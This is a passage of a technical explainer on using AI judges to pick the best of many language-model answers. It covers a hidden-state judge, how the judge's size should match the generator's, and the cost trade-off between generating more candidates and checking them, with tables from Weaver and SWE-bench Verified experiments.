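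A language model produces a list of internal numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it writes. The judge takes the hidden states from every candidate's final answer. It can compare tokens within one answer, across equivalent answers, and across the whole pool. It also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, and then estimates the probability that each answer is correct.

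On competition-style mathematics problems, the method improved accuracy with 64 candidates by up to 6% over strong alternatives. To test whether the shared information caused the improvement, the researchers trained a version with the same design that received one candidate at a time. They also combined that version's scores with voting, so the comparison included a selector that already used agreement between answers.

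The judge's other advantage is speed. It took 0.006 seconds to judge 16 candidates, compared with about 130 seconds for a method that prompts a language model to read all the solutions and pick one. This is fast enough to run the judge while the candidates are still being written. When used this way, the system stopped as soon as one intermediate answer scored high enough, and it matched the accuracy of other judges in less than half the time.

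The method requires access to the generator's hidden states and a large training set of problems with known answers. The generator in the experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Matching the judge to the generator

A stronger judge is the most obvious remedy, and earlier experiments support it. In JETTS, recovery on mathematics was higher when the judge was larger relative to the generator. Agrawal and colleagues turned a loss into a gain by having a stronger model check the solutions instead of the model that wrote them.

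Weaver's results show why a judge's size alone is a poor guide to how well it closes the gap. The paper repeats its experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator and judges no larger than that.

| Benchmark | Coverage, 8B generator | Gap, 8B generator and small judges | Coverage, 70B generator | Gap, 70B generator and larger judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99.2% | 19.2 | 98.6% | 5.2 |
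| GPQA-Diamond | 95.2% | 48.1 | 81.0% | 8.9 |
| MMLU College | 98.5% | 12.8 | 96.0% | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 96.8% | 29.6 | 92.0% | 1.8 |

The judges and the generator both changed, so the table can't show how much of the wider gap comes from weaker judges. On GPQA-Diamond, the smaller generator had much higher coverage even though its answers were less accurate. Its answers probably varied more, and because each question has four options, some of the extra coverage likely comes from lucky guesses.

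The small models together averaged 70.0% across the four benchmarks, close to the roughly 72% that the large generator reached with majority vote. But a single answer from the large generator was correct 68.4% of the time. If computation is proportional to model size and answers are equally long, generating 100 answers with the small model takes about 11 times as much computation as that single answer, not counting the judging. When a larger generator is available, using it may therefore be a better use of computation than adding a judge to a smaller one.

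### Dividing computation between solving and checking

Sampling more candidates raises coverage. Improving the judge raises recovery, and is the better choice when judge-selected accuracy is far below coverage.

The share of tokens used for judging varies widely between tasks. In one of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software experiments, judging accounted for 2.8% of all tokens, because writing eight patches took about 15.5 million tokens of exploring code and running commands. On GSM-Plus, judging accounted for 98%, because the generator needed only about 3,600 tokens for eight short solutions, while the judge used about 217,000 to compare them. Judging each candidate adds relatively few tokens when candidates take far more tokens to produce than to read.

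This also affects how much checking is needed to beat majority voting. The Weaver paper notes that earlier methods sometimes needed 10 to 128 times as much computation per question to do so. Where answers are easy to count, that computation could instead be used for more votes or a better generator.

The return on judging can fall quickly, as we see when we add costs to the earlier results for GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified. Generating eight patches cost $0.899 per task.

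| Way of judging | Comparisons per task | Judging cost per task | Tasks solved | Recovery over a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0.000 | 68.40% | 0% |
| Knockout tournament, three votes per match | 20 | $0.052 | 75.20% | 64% |
| Every pair, one vote | 26 | $0.070 | 75.48% | 67% |
| Every pair, three votes | 78 | $0.205 | 76.16% | 73% |
| Every pair, 15 votes | 368 | $0.955 | 75.89% | 71% |

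Once the patches exist, using one vote per pair costs seven cents per task and solves an extra 7.08% of tasks, or about $1 per additional task solved. Including the cost of the seven extra patches raises this to about $12. Going from one vote to three costs about $20 per additional task solved, and going from three to 15 brings no improvement.

Generating eight more patches would be a far worse use of the money, because it would double the generation cost and raise coverage by only 0.2 points. Even with a perfect judge, each additional solved task would cost at least $450.

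Judges that gather evidence can be much slower. When an agent used *Agent-as-a-Verifier* while it worked, and could correct its mistakes before finishing, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. That delay may be acceptable for a change to a payment system that would be expensive to repair later, but not for a suggestion that a programmer can test in a few seconds.
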